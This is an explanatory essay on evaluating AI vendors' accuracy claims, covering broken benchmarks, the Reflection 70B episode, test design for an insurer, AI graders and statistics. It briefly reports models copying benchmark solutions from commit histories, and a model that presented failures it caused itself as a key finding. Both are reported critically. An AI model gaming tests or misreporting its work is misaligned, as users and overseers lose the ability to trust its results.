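Tests that check too little could explain some of those passes, and copying could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. A model can do this even if its training data is uncontaminated, because the answer is in the files it receives during the test.

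In OpenAI's audit, engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so there may be more faults among the rest. Including unflagged tasks for comparison might also have shown how often the engineers find fault with sound tasks.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. The research group Epoch AI reviews benchmarks made by others. In one batch, it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on another four because their makers had published too little information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

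### Reflection 70B

Sometimes outsiders can't reproduce a launch score. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes his claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". GPT-4o was then OpenAI's main model, so beating it would have been remarkable for a small company.

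Reflection 70B was a modified version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had made free to download. Shumer said a technique called reflection tuning had taught it to check its answers for mistakes before giving them. VentureBeat repeated the claim in its headline, *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world*, and credited part of the model's "success" to training data from a startup called Glaive.

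Shumer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. Artificial Analysis ran it within days. It found that Reflection 70B performed about as well as the older Llama 3 70B and clearly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*. The modifications seemed to have made the model worse.

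The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports Shumer's explanation that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights. He gave Artificial Analysis access to a version on a private server, but it still couldn't match his scores. Some users alleged that the server was passing their questions to another company's model. Five days after the launch, Shumer wrote, "I got ahead of myself", and apologised.

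A few weeks later, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published an account of what had happened. He said a bug in his testing code had inflated the scores on two mathematics benchmarks, and denied that the server had used anyone else's model. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* quotes Shumer as saying he was still validating the model himself.

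The bug plausibly explains the mathematics scores. The faulty upload doesn't explain the other scores, because the private version also fell short, and the upload should not have affected it. Outsiders never learned for certain which model had answered their questions on the private server. A test through a vendor's private server is therefore weaker evidence than a test of downloaded weights or of the product that customers can buy.

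### Equal scores and unequal work

A benchmark score can be honestly reported, reproducible and free of contamination, and still not measure the work a customer needs. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and Fable averaged 82% while Astra averaged 65%.

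People at Epoch graded the work by hand, against the standard they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round, explains the method. Each task has a list of requirements, and the score is the percentage that the model's work meets. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

A 65% average doesn't mean that 65% of the tasks were done well enough to use. In the earlier round, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed.

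Hong and colleagues suggest that models do better on benchmarks than in real work partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and AI companies sometimes train models for the test. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Mowshowitz similarly thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wants. Most benchmark questions state exactly what they want done, so they wouldn't reveal that weakness.

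The earlier round also suggests that a model can improve on benchmarks without improving at work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in that round. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's next model gained 17 points and OpenAI's gained nothing. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's own index.

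Epoch's test is small, though. The earlier round had 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so a few unusual tasks could account for much of the 17-point gap. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the two models the other way round on a larger set of 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Rankings on "real work" depend on which work is tested, so a buyer whose work resembles neither set of tasks can't rely on either ranking.

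### When a public score deserves weight

Benchmarks are still useful for narrowing down a long list of products. They are easy to consult, cover far more models than any buyer could test, and usually separate strong models from weak ones. The two models that led Epoch's real-work test in October were also at or near the top of its index.

Scores for a particular field can be more informative than an overall index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Kan and colleagues later tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and found the same weakness in software engineering that the earlier breakdown had pointed to.

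Small differences in benchmark scores deserve little weight. By late October, Fable 5.1's score on Epoch's overall index had risen from 164 to 166 although the model was the same, a change as large as GPT-6 Astra's original lead. A tie may mean only that the test is too easy, as in the early Jev papers where nearly every strong model passed.

A third party's score is more informative if the tasks are secret and known to be fair. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation tried to meet both conditions with ARC-AGI-2. The foundation reports top scores only on private tasks, and it kept a task only if at least two ordinary people had solved it. That second check would have caught many of the impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks aren't completely secret when commercial models are tested, because they have to pass through the vendor's servers.

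It also helps if the tester decides what to publish. ARC Prize released GPT-6 Astra's lower score along with the higher one, which a vendor might not have done.

### What a score needs before anyone can interpret it

OpenAI's launch claim of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 gives only the model, the benchmark and the score. ARC Prize's page provides most of the missing details.

| Detail | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% |
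|---|---|
| Settings | "High" reasoning effort, the third highest of six levels |
| Tester | ARC Prize, which also made the benchmark |
| Questions | A semi-private set, which the public can't see |
| Measure | How efficiently the model completes levels, compared with people |
| Human baseline | The median number of actions among people who completed each level |
| Test setup | The Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning |
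| Selection | The best of six effort levels, which averaged 98.3% |
| Cost | About $19,000 for the run |

Selection made little difference here, since the worst of the six levels still scored 96.7%. The setup made a difference of 37 points.

A buyer should also find out how many attempts the model had at each question and how the tester combined them. A model that succeeds at a task 70% of the time will pass 99.8% of the time if it gets five independent attempts and the tester counts the best one, but only 17% of the time if all five must succeed. A programmer who can run the tests and discard failed attempts may care about the first figure, but a company that lets the model issue refunds unsupervised should care about the second.

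## How should a buyer design a test of the claim?

A buyer can learn more from a few hundred of its own cases than from most public benchmarks, and it doesn't need a research team. An insurer, for example, might receive about 2,000 letters a month from brokers seeking cover for their clients' homes. Clerks read each letter and type ten policy terms into a database, including the start date, the sum insured, the excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) and any exclusions. A vendor offers the insurer a tool that extracts these terms automatically, and claims on its website that the tool is "99% accurate".

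### Turn the claim into a statement that a result could refute

The insurer first needs to know whether the 99% refers to terms or whole letters. If the tool gets 99% of terms right and its errors are independent, it gets all ten terms right in 0.99^10 = 90.4% of letters, so about one letter in ten contains a mistake. Fewer letters would contain mistakes if the errors cluster in a few badly scanned ones. If the vendor means that the tool gets every term right in 99% of letters, only one letter in a hundred contains a mistake.

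The measured accuracy also depends on whether the test counts blanks. Suppose the letters state 1,000 terms, and the tool fills in 900 of them and gets 891 right. It is 99% accurate on the terms it fills in, but 89.1% accurate on all of them.

Suppose the vendor replies that it means terms and counts a blank as an error. The insurer can then write a claim to test: "Version 3.2, on its standard settings, correctly extracts at least 99% of the terms stated in the letters that brokers sent us from April to September."

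*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, calls this kind of check "claim validation." Separately, the insurer wants to know whether the tool would do the job better than its clerks. A tool that gets 97% of terms right falls short of the vendor's claim but may still be worth buying if the clerks get 95%.

### What to ask the vendor for

The insurer should ask for five things before it tests anything.

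| Request | What the insurer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A description of the test data | Whether the vendor used letters like the insurer's, how many, and who chose them |
| The definition of an error | Whether blanks, partial answers and wrong formats count |
| The version and settings tested | Whether the vendor tested the product it is selling |
| The failures | Whether the errors have a pattern, such as handwritten amendments |
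| The raw outputs and the right answers | What the score would be under the insurer's own rules |

Vendors can have good reasons to withhold some of this. The letters may belong to other customers, and a test set that circulates widely can end up in training data. But the vendor could still describe the letters and show some failures with the names removed. Withholding the version number or the definition of an error is much harder to justify, because neither contains private data.

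A refusal means that the insurer can't check the 99% and should give it little weight until it has results of its own, though the claim may still be true. The legal research tool that Thomson Reuters at first withheld from researchers turned out worse than its main rival, but one case can't show that vendors who refuse usually have bad results. The insurer should also check that the vendor's terms allow testing, because some contracts restrict it.

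### Choose the letters at random, then add hard ones

The letters should come from the insurer's own recent work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a Singaporean trial of AI testing, warns against expecting existing test data to be fit for purpose. The insurer can list all 12,000 letters from the past six months in a spreadsheet, give each a random number, sort by that number and take the first 500, or more or fewer depending on how precise an answer it needs. It must not replace a letter because the scan is poor or the broker writes badly, since the tool would have to read those letters too.

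A random sample will contain few of the strangest letters, so the insurer should also put together a set of about 100 awkward ones. Half could be hard letters, such as those that cover two houses or give two different figures for the sum insured. The other half should each leave out at least one term. The right output for a missing term is a blank, so a tool that always fills in the box will get it wrong. The insurer should report this set's score separately, because awkward letters would make up a sixth of a combined test but perhaps a fiftieth of the letters it actually handles.

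If the vendor wants to adjust the tool to the insurer's letters, it should use letters other than the 500 set aside for the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the EU, describes tuning a system on the cases used for the final score as one of the most common and most serious mistakes. It suggests trying out a handful of cases by hand, tuning on 70% to 80% of the rest, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. An insurer with 12,000 letters doesn't need to follow those percentages, as long as the vendor never sees the 500 test letters.

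The tool also shouldn't have access to the insurer's database during the test, because the clerks have already entered the right terms there and the tool could copy them.

### Fix the rules, then grade blind

Before anyone runs the tool, the insurer should write down how it will score answers and what result would count as a pass. "1 May 2026" and "01/05/26" should count as the same date. A wrong sum insured could leave a family unable to rebuild its house, while a misspelt street name may do no harm, so the insurer should count serious errors separately. It might set three pass marks:

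- The tool gets at least 99% of terms right in the random sample, as the vendor claims.
- It makes fewer errors than the clerks in the sum insured, the excess and the exclusions.
- It leaves at least 95% of missing terms blank.

Emailing these rules to the vendor creates a dated record and lets the vendor object early. Researchers call this preregistration. Ibrahim and Zaki, who tested Jev on social science texts, predicted in advance that on the median task, Jev would be at least 85% accurate when its confidence was 90% or more. The result was 81.5%. Without the written prediction, they could easily have described that figure as a success.

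Two clerks should then each read the letters and record the ten terms without seeing the tool's output or each other's answers. Someone who has just seen the tool's answer is more likely to agree with it. A third person settles the clerks' disagreements, and the result is the answer key.

Exclusions are harder to grade because two people can summarise the same clause correctly in different words, so graders have to judge each summary. Someone should shuffle the tool's summaries with the clerks' and remove anything that identifies the source. Otherwise, clerks who fear for their jobs may mark the tool harshly, and a manager who proposed buying it may be too lenient.

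The vendor should be able to dispute errors afterwards under the same rules, but the insurer should also recheck a random sample of the answers it marked right. Rechecking just the tool's apparent errors can only raise the score, because it catches cases where the answer key was wrong and the tool was right but misses cases where both were wrong.

### Compare the tool with the clerks and with something cheap

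The insurer already has its clerks' original entries for the same 500 letters, so it can score those entries against the new key at almost no cost. It shouldn't use them as the key, because they contain the errors it wants to measure.

The insurer should also try a cheap alternative, such as a general-purpose language model with a one-paragraph instruction. If that gets 98.5% of terms right, the insurer has to decide whether the last half point is worth the vendor's price. A contractor could also use the insurer's years of letters and matching records to train a small model for this one job. In Ibrahim and Zaki's results for judging empathy, none of the 2026 models scored above 31.4 on macro-F1, while an older and much smaller model, which other researchers had trained on examples of the task, had scored 71.6. Part of that lead may come from learning how the people who labelled this dataset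 made their judgements, but an insurer would also want a model to learn its own conventions.

### Repeat and reword the requests

AI systems can give different answers to the same request. Tang and Zheng, who audited the early papers on Jev, mention a test on contracts in which 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers repeated the same requests. That is 0.8%, close to the 1% error rate that a 99% claim allows.

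Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why repeated runs matter even when the average score is steady. Suppose two tools each get 99% of terms right, but one always misreads handwritten letters while the other makes mistakes in different letters on each run. The insurer can send the handwritten letters to a clerk, but it can't tell which of the second tool's letters to check. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. They found that AI agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded an instruction.

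The insurer could run 50 of its letters five times each. It could then retype some of them with the paragraphs in another order, or with "deductible" in place of "excess", and see whether the extracted terms change. Small changes to the input can matter at this level of accuracy. When Ibrahim and Zaki added one line to their prompts asking for a confidence score, accuracy on their pilot tasks rose or fell by a median of 1.7 points.

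Tang and Zheng describe a study in which researchers added to a text without changing the right answer. Neutral additions reversed 2.2% of Jev's correct decisions, while additions optimised to mislead it reversed 61.4%. An insurer receives letters from people who may gain from a mistake, so it should include a few misleading letters in its hard set.

### Run the tool alongside the clerks

A tool that passes should next process live letters for a month or two while the clerks work as usual without seeing its output. This can reveal problems that old letters don't, such as outages, a new broker's unfamiliar template or an update that changes the tool's behaviour. The insurer should keep the 500 letters and test the tool on them again after every update.

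The insurer then has to decide how much to rely on the tool. The Princeton researchers note that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that helps a person but not for one that works alone. That assumes the person checks the system's work. Clerks who see a form already filled in, and nearly always right, may stop reading the letters. The insurer can measure this by planting a few known errors and counting how many the clerks catch.

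### When an AI model can do the grading

The insurer hardly needs an AI grader, because ordinary software can compare dates and amounts with the answer key. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a test of AI-written reference entries, graded 94.1% of fields this way. At that rate, the insurer's staff would need to judge only about 300 of 5,000 terms.

A buyer testing a tool that writes long answers may have thousands of answers to mark, and an AI model is much cheaper than an expert. But the model's own error rate can easily be higher than the one it is supposed to measure. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It was too strict, sometimes failing answers that were right but not specific enough. It accepted only 62.1% of the answers, compared with 72% for people, and rejected 15% of the answers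 that people accepted. At that rejection rate, a tool that is really 99% accurate would score about 84%.

Other models are too lenient. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether AI models could find faulty items in language tests. On a French test, models that had to pick the better of two sentences agreed with human judges about 90% of the time but found only 38% to 46% of the faulty items. When faults are rare, a model can miss most of them and still have high agreement, just as it can have high accuracy.

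Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders each pass 95% of answers. If they chose which answers to pass at random, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. If they actually agree on 93% of answers, their kappa is only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

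A sensible standard is that the AI grader should agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes AI graders that met this standard. On one of three measures, the AI grader's kappa with the experts was 0.77, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* fell short, since the paper's figures imply a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two people.

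An AI grader that agrees with human experts on one kind of question may not agree with them on another. In *LegalScope* (2026), two Chinese lawyers graded answers without seeing the model's name, the automatic scores or each other's grades. The AI grades matched theirs closely on exam questions with reference answers. On real cases, the correlation was only 0.31 for individual answers but 0.70 for each model's average. An AI grader may therefore be useful for comparing products but poor at identifying wrong answers.

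Adding another AI grader is a weak check. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared AI graders with human labels on nine sets of material. On all seven that used graded scales, the AI graders agreed with each other more than with people. When Perplexity's Decider, a model similar to Jev, was confidently wrong, other companies' models gave the same wrong verdict 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models repeated the errors too. Checking that a grader is consistent isn't enough either, because it can make the same mistake every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that AI graders tend to favour their own writing, so a buyer should avoid grading a tool with the model it runs on.

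The best check on an AI grader is for people to grade a random sample of the answers, including ones the AI grader passed. They can also use the sample to correct the score. Suppose the AI grader passes 95% of 5,000 answers. In a random sample of 300, it passes 96% and people pass 98%. The AI grader's pass rate is 2 points too low in the sample, so a better estimate for the full set is 97%. Statisticians have developed this idea into a method called prediction-powered inference.

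### What makes a replication independent

Someone else may have already tested the product. An independent replication is a repeat test of a claim by people who have no stake in the result and don't need the vendor's approval. To judge how independent a test was, a buyer can ask who chose the data, who paid, who had access to the product, and who could block publication.

In Vals AI's legal tests, the vendors didn't choose the data, but they could keep their own results private. A tester paid by a vendor can still get correct results, but one who hopes for more work has a reason to please the vendor. A fixed fee and a published plan reduce the risk of bias. The tester should have access to the product on sale, as the confusion over Reflection 70B's private server showed.

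Access alone isn't enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. In 2026, NIST began a programme that addresses the choice of data by testing models on data their makers haven't seen. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme starts with image analysis, so it won't yet help a company that wants to process letters.

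The insurer's own test does well on all four questions, provided that the manager who wants the tool doesn't run the test. Even a fully independent test on another company's letters wouldn't replace it, because those letters may be easier than the insurer's.

### A checklist, and how it compares with NIST's

Tang and Zheng based a 14-item checklist on the weaknesses they found in the early Jev papers. The checklist is for models that choose from fixed options, but most of it applies to other products. The table restates the items in more general terms. Its last column gives the number of papers that met the original item, out of those to which it clearly applied. Tang and Zheng didn't score five items because the papers didn't give enough information.

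| Item | The insurer's version | Papers that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the product with an ordinary model of the same kind | Give a general language model the same letters | 5 of 26 |
| If unsure cases go to a stronger system, try a cheap model as the first stage | Let the cheap model pass on letters it is unsure about | 1 of 5 |
| Compare it with a model trained for the task | Train a small model on past letters and records | 7 of 13 |
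| Check that the test can separate good products from bad | Make sure that the cheap model doesn't also get nearly everything right | Not scored |
| Repeat and reword requests, and compare individual answers | Run 50 letters five times | 17 of 26 |
| Change the names of options but not their meanings | Rename the "excess" field "deductible" | 1 of 27 |
| Say where the cases and right answers came from | Record how staff drew the letters and wrote the key | Not scored |
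| Record the exact version and date | Note "version 3.2" and the day of each run | Not scored |
| Give a margin of error | Report a range as well as a score | 15 of 27 |
| Disclose choices made after seeing results | Log every change to the scoring rules | Not scored |
| Check calibration | Compare stated confidence with accuracy | 13 of 17 |
| Check the most confident answers for each task | Count confident errors in each of the ten terms | Not scored |
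| Set confidence thresholds on separate data | Choose the cut-off for human review before the final test | 7 of 7 |
| Measure speed with and without stored answers | Time new letters as well as repeated ones | 3 of 20 |

NIST's January 2026 draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, divides the guidance into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. Like Tang and Zheng, NIST wants testers to report their uncertainty.

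NIST's draft is stronger on planning. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft tells testers to start by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the result, which Tang and Zheng's list assumes they have already done. The draft also warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers, and advises against claiming more than a test can support.

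Tang and Zheng are stronger on confidence scores. The Princeton researchers criticised NIST's draft for not asking testers to collect them, and for treating repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. An insurer that plans for clerks to check only the low-confidence letters would need both the scores and the repeated runs. Smith also reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with verifiable answers. Extracting a start date fits that description, but writing a tactful reply to a bereaved customer doesn't.

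Neither document is a buyer's manual, but a newer NIST draft may come closer. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations.

### What if the buyer can't afford this?

At three minutes a letter, two clerks would need about 60 hours in total to write the key for 600 letters. That is little time for an insurer about to hand over 24,000 letters a year, but a broker with four employees could reasonably object that it can't spare it. The International Network acknowledges in its guidance that it is an open question which steps testers with few resources should prioritize.

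A small buyer could do the following in two or three days of staff time:

1. Write the claim, the scoring rules and the pass mark on one page, and email it to the vendor along with a request for its error definition and version number.
2. Draw 100 recent letters at random and add 20 awkward ones, including some with missing terms.
3. Have one person write the key before seeing any output. Have another check every disagreement between the key and the tool, plus 20 random answers on which they agree.
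4. Score the existing records and a cheap language model on the same letters.
5. Run ten of the letters three times.
6. Use the tool alongside the current process for two weeks.

Testing a hundred letters can't show whether a tool is 99% or 98% accurate, but it would easily reveal one that is 90% accurate. A buyer who has to simplify the test can cut the rewording and the specially trained model first. The random draw and the key should be cut last, because without them even a larger test could be badly wrong.

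Several small firms could also share the cost by pooling letters through a trade association. If the tool's errors would be cheap and easy to reverse, a short trial with a refund may be enough. A firm that can't afford even the small test, and would be badly hurt by a wrong sum insured, should keep having a person read every letter.

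## How many test cases are enough, and what do the results show?

The number of letters the insurer needs depends on the error rate it wants to rule out. The vendor claims its tool extracts 99% of policy terms correctly. Testing a few hundred terms can reveal that the tool is much less accurate than that, but reliably telling 99% from 98% takes over a thousand.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose the insurer picks one term at random from each of n letters, and the tool gets them all right. If the tool's true error rate is p, it gets any one term right with probability 1 − p. It gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n if the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one letter doesn't change the chance of an error in another.

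A clean result doesn't show that p is zero, but it makes a high p implausible. By convention, testers rule out any error rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 letters without an error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, which is three times the claimed 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, gives a version for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

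| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if none is wrong | Cases needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |

The last row is the standard for a claim like the one Pieces made about severe hallucinations. A large vendor may easily have 300,000 outputs, but having someone check them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. Some claims can't be verified this way. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error.

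The rule also assumes that the checkers would have noticed an error. Drug researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial reported a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects.

A test that allows no errors can reject a good tool. A tool with an error rate of 0.5%, half what the vendor claims, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. A buyer that wants a good tool to have a reasonable chance of passing should therefore plan a larger test and allow some errors.

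### When a test finds some errors

Suppose the insurer checks one term from each of 200 letters and finds 6 errors, or 3%. The exact 95% interval, 1.1% to 6.4%, contains every error rate that is reasonably compatible with this result. A tool with a true error rate of 1.1% would make 6 or more errors in 200 letters only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 6.4% would make 6 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Spreadsheets and free online calculators can calculate this interval.

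The interval just excludes the claimed 1%. A tool with a 1% error rate would make 6 or more errors in 200 cases about 1.6% of the time, so the vendor could have been unlucky, but probably wasn't. With 5 errors, the interval would have been 0.8% to 5.7%, which is consistent with the claim.

Many textbooks teach a shortcut, which is to take the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives

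3% ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) = 0.6% to 5.4%

This would wrongly suggest that the result is compatible with a 1% error rate. The shortcut fails completely when a test finds no errors, because it then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing language models, advises against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

With a small test, the insurer can also easily miss a false claim. If the tool's true error rate were 2%, double the vendor's claim, testing 200 independent terms would rule out the claimed 1% only about a fifth of the time. The insurer would need about 1,200 independent terms for an 80% chance of doing so. Passing a 200-case test is therefore weak evidence that the tool is 99% accurate, although failing one can be fairly strong evidence that it isn't.

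### Ten terms from one letter

The insurer can get more information from each letter by checking all ten terms. Suppose it does this for the 500 letters in its main test, and the tool gets 100 of the 5,000 terms wrong, or 2%. If the errors were independent of one another, the interval would be 1.6% to 2.4%.

They aren't independent, because a bad scan can spoil most of a letter. Suppose that five badly scanned letters contain eight errors each and 60 other letters contain one each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for this. With ten terms in every letter, the calculation comes to

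standard error = √(Σ (errors in the letter − average errors per letter)²) / number of terms

The sum over all 500 letters, including the 435 without errors, is 360. The standard error is therefore √360 / 5,000 = 0.38 percentage points, and the interval is 1.3% to 2.7%. This is nearly twice as wide as the first interval, but it still excludes 1%. The tool is probably between 97.3% and 98.7% accurate, which is good but less than the vendor claims.

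The correction can be larger than this. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

Running the tool on the same letters again doesn't add independent cases either. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct figure was 7.3. More attempts would measure performance on those 20 tasks more precisely but give no information about tasks outside the sample.

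NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The insurer needs generalized accuracy, because it already knows what is in the 500 test letters. The announcement summarises Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which recommends a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. This often gives narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions. An insurer with one tool to test can manage without it.

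### Comparing two tools on the same letters

The insurer also gave the same 500 letters to a cheap general-purpose language model. Suppose the vendor's tool gets every term right in 435 letters (87%) and the cheap model in 417 (83.4%). If the two had read different letters, chance could easily explain the gap, because equally good tools would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time.

But they read the same letters, so the insurer needs to count only those that one got right and the other got wrong.

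| | Cheap model right | Cheap model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's tool right | 405 | 30 |
| Vendor's tool wrong | 12 | 53 |

The two differ on 42 letters, and the vendor's tool was right on 30 of them. If they were equally good, each of the 42 would be like a coin toss. In 42 tosses, a fair coin splits 30 to 12 or more unevenly, in either direction, only 0.8% of the time. The vendor's tool is therefore almost certainly better, by about 18 letters in every 500.

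Pairing makes the comparison more precise because the two systems tend to fail on the same difficult letters, and those shared failures cancel out. Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. The insurer can compare the tool with its clerks in the same way.

### What can still spoil the result

*Graders' mistakes.* Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a formula for how an imperfect grader changes a measured error rate:

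measured rate = f + (d − f) × true rate

Here d is the share of real errors that the grader catches, and f is the share of right answers that it wrongly fails. Suppose the insurer's graders catch 90% of errors and wrongly fail 1% of right answers. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 1% + 0.89 × 1% = 1.9%. The insurer measured almost exactly this rate, so grading errors could explain the whole result.

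The insurer can check this quickly by reviewing the 100 apparent errors. If the graders were that careless, about half would be false alarms. Feng and colleagues' method estimates d and f from a small set of answers that people have checked, and widens the margin of error to account for uncertainty in those estimates. For a claim as strict as 99%, the checked set can't be very small. If the insurer estimated f as 1% from 300 right answers, the standard error of that estimate alone would be about 0.6 percentage points.

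Faulty answer keys also affect well-known benchmarks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a customer-service test in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they kept only the other 26 tasks, measured accuracy rose for all the AI systems.

*Rare but severe errors.* Suppose the tool didn't get the sum insured badly wrong in any of the 500 letters. By the rule of three, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.6%, or more than 140 of the 24,000 letters the insurer receives each year. To reduce that upper limit, the insurer could run the tool on 3,000 old letters and have software compare only the sums insured with its records. People would then read only the letters where the two differ. This would miss cases where the tool and the clerk made the same mistake, but it takes much less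 work than grading every term.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in could give a good score to a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

*Testing until the score looks good.* A tool with a true accuracy of 98% will score 99% or better on about 24% of 200-case tests. If the vendor runs five such tests on different cases and publishes the best, it has a 74% chance of reporting at least 99%. Stopping a test as soon as the score looks good also makes a high score more likely. The insurer should fix the number of letters before it starts. If it might want to extend the test, it can split the 5% allowance between the two stages by using a 97.5% interval at each.

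*Updates after the test.* When the insurer retests the tool after an update, it can compare the old and new versions on the same letters. If nine letters that used to be right are now wrong and only one has gone from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals even without an update, because the documents and databases a system uses also change.

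### Average accuracy and consistency

Many vendors now sell AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps. An agent for the insurer might read a letter, look up the customer, calculate a premium, update the database and send a reply. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is

0.99^20 = 0.82

To complete 99% of these tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.95% of steps right, or make about one error in 2,000 steps. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. If it can fix some of its mistakes, it will complete more tasks at the same per-step accuracy.

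Testers measure an agent's consistency over repeated runs as the chance that it succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, which they write as pass^k. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts.) If the chance of success on task i is p_i, and attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average of p_i^k over all tasks

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on this measure. An agent that always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest has a pass^5 of 90%, while one with a 90% chance of success at every task has a pass^5 of only 59%. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in two sets of reasoning questions. Language models averaged about 83% on both sets, but were more consistent across attempts on word problems about small tables than on formal logic questions.

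*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating a car insurance claim. Each model tried each task 20 times, and software checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed.

| Model | Average success | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
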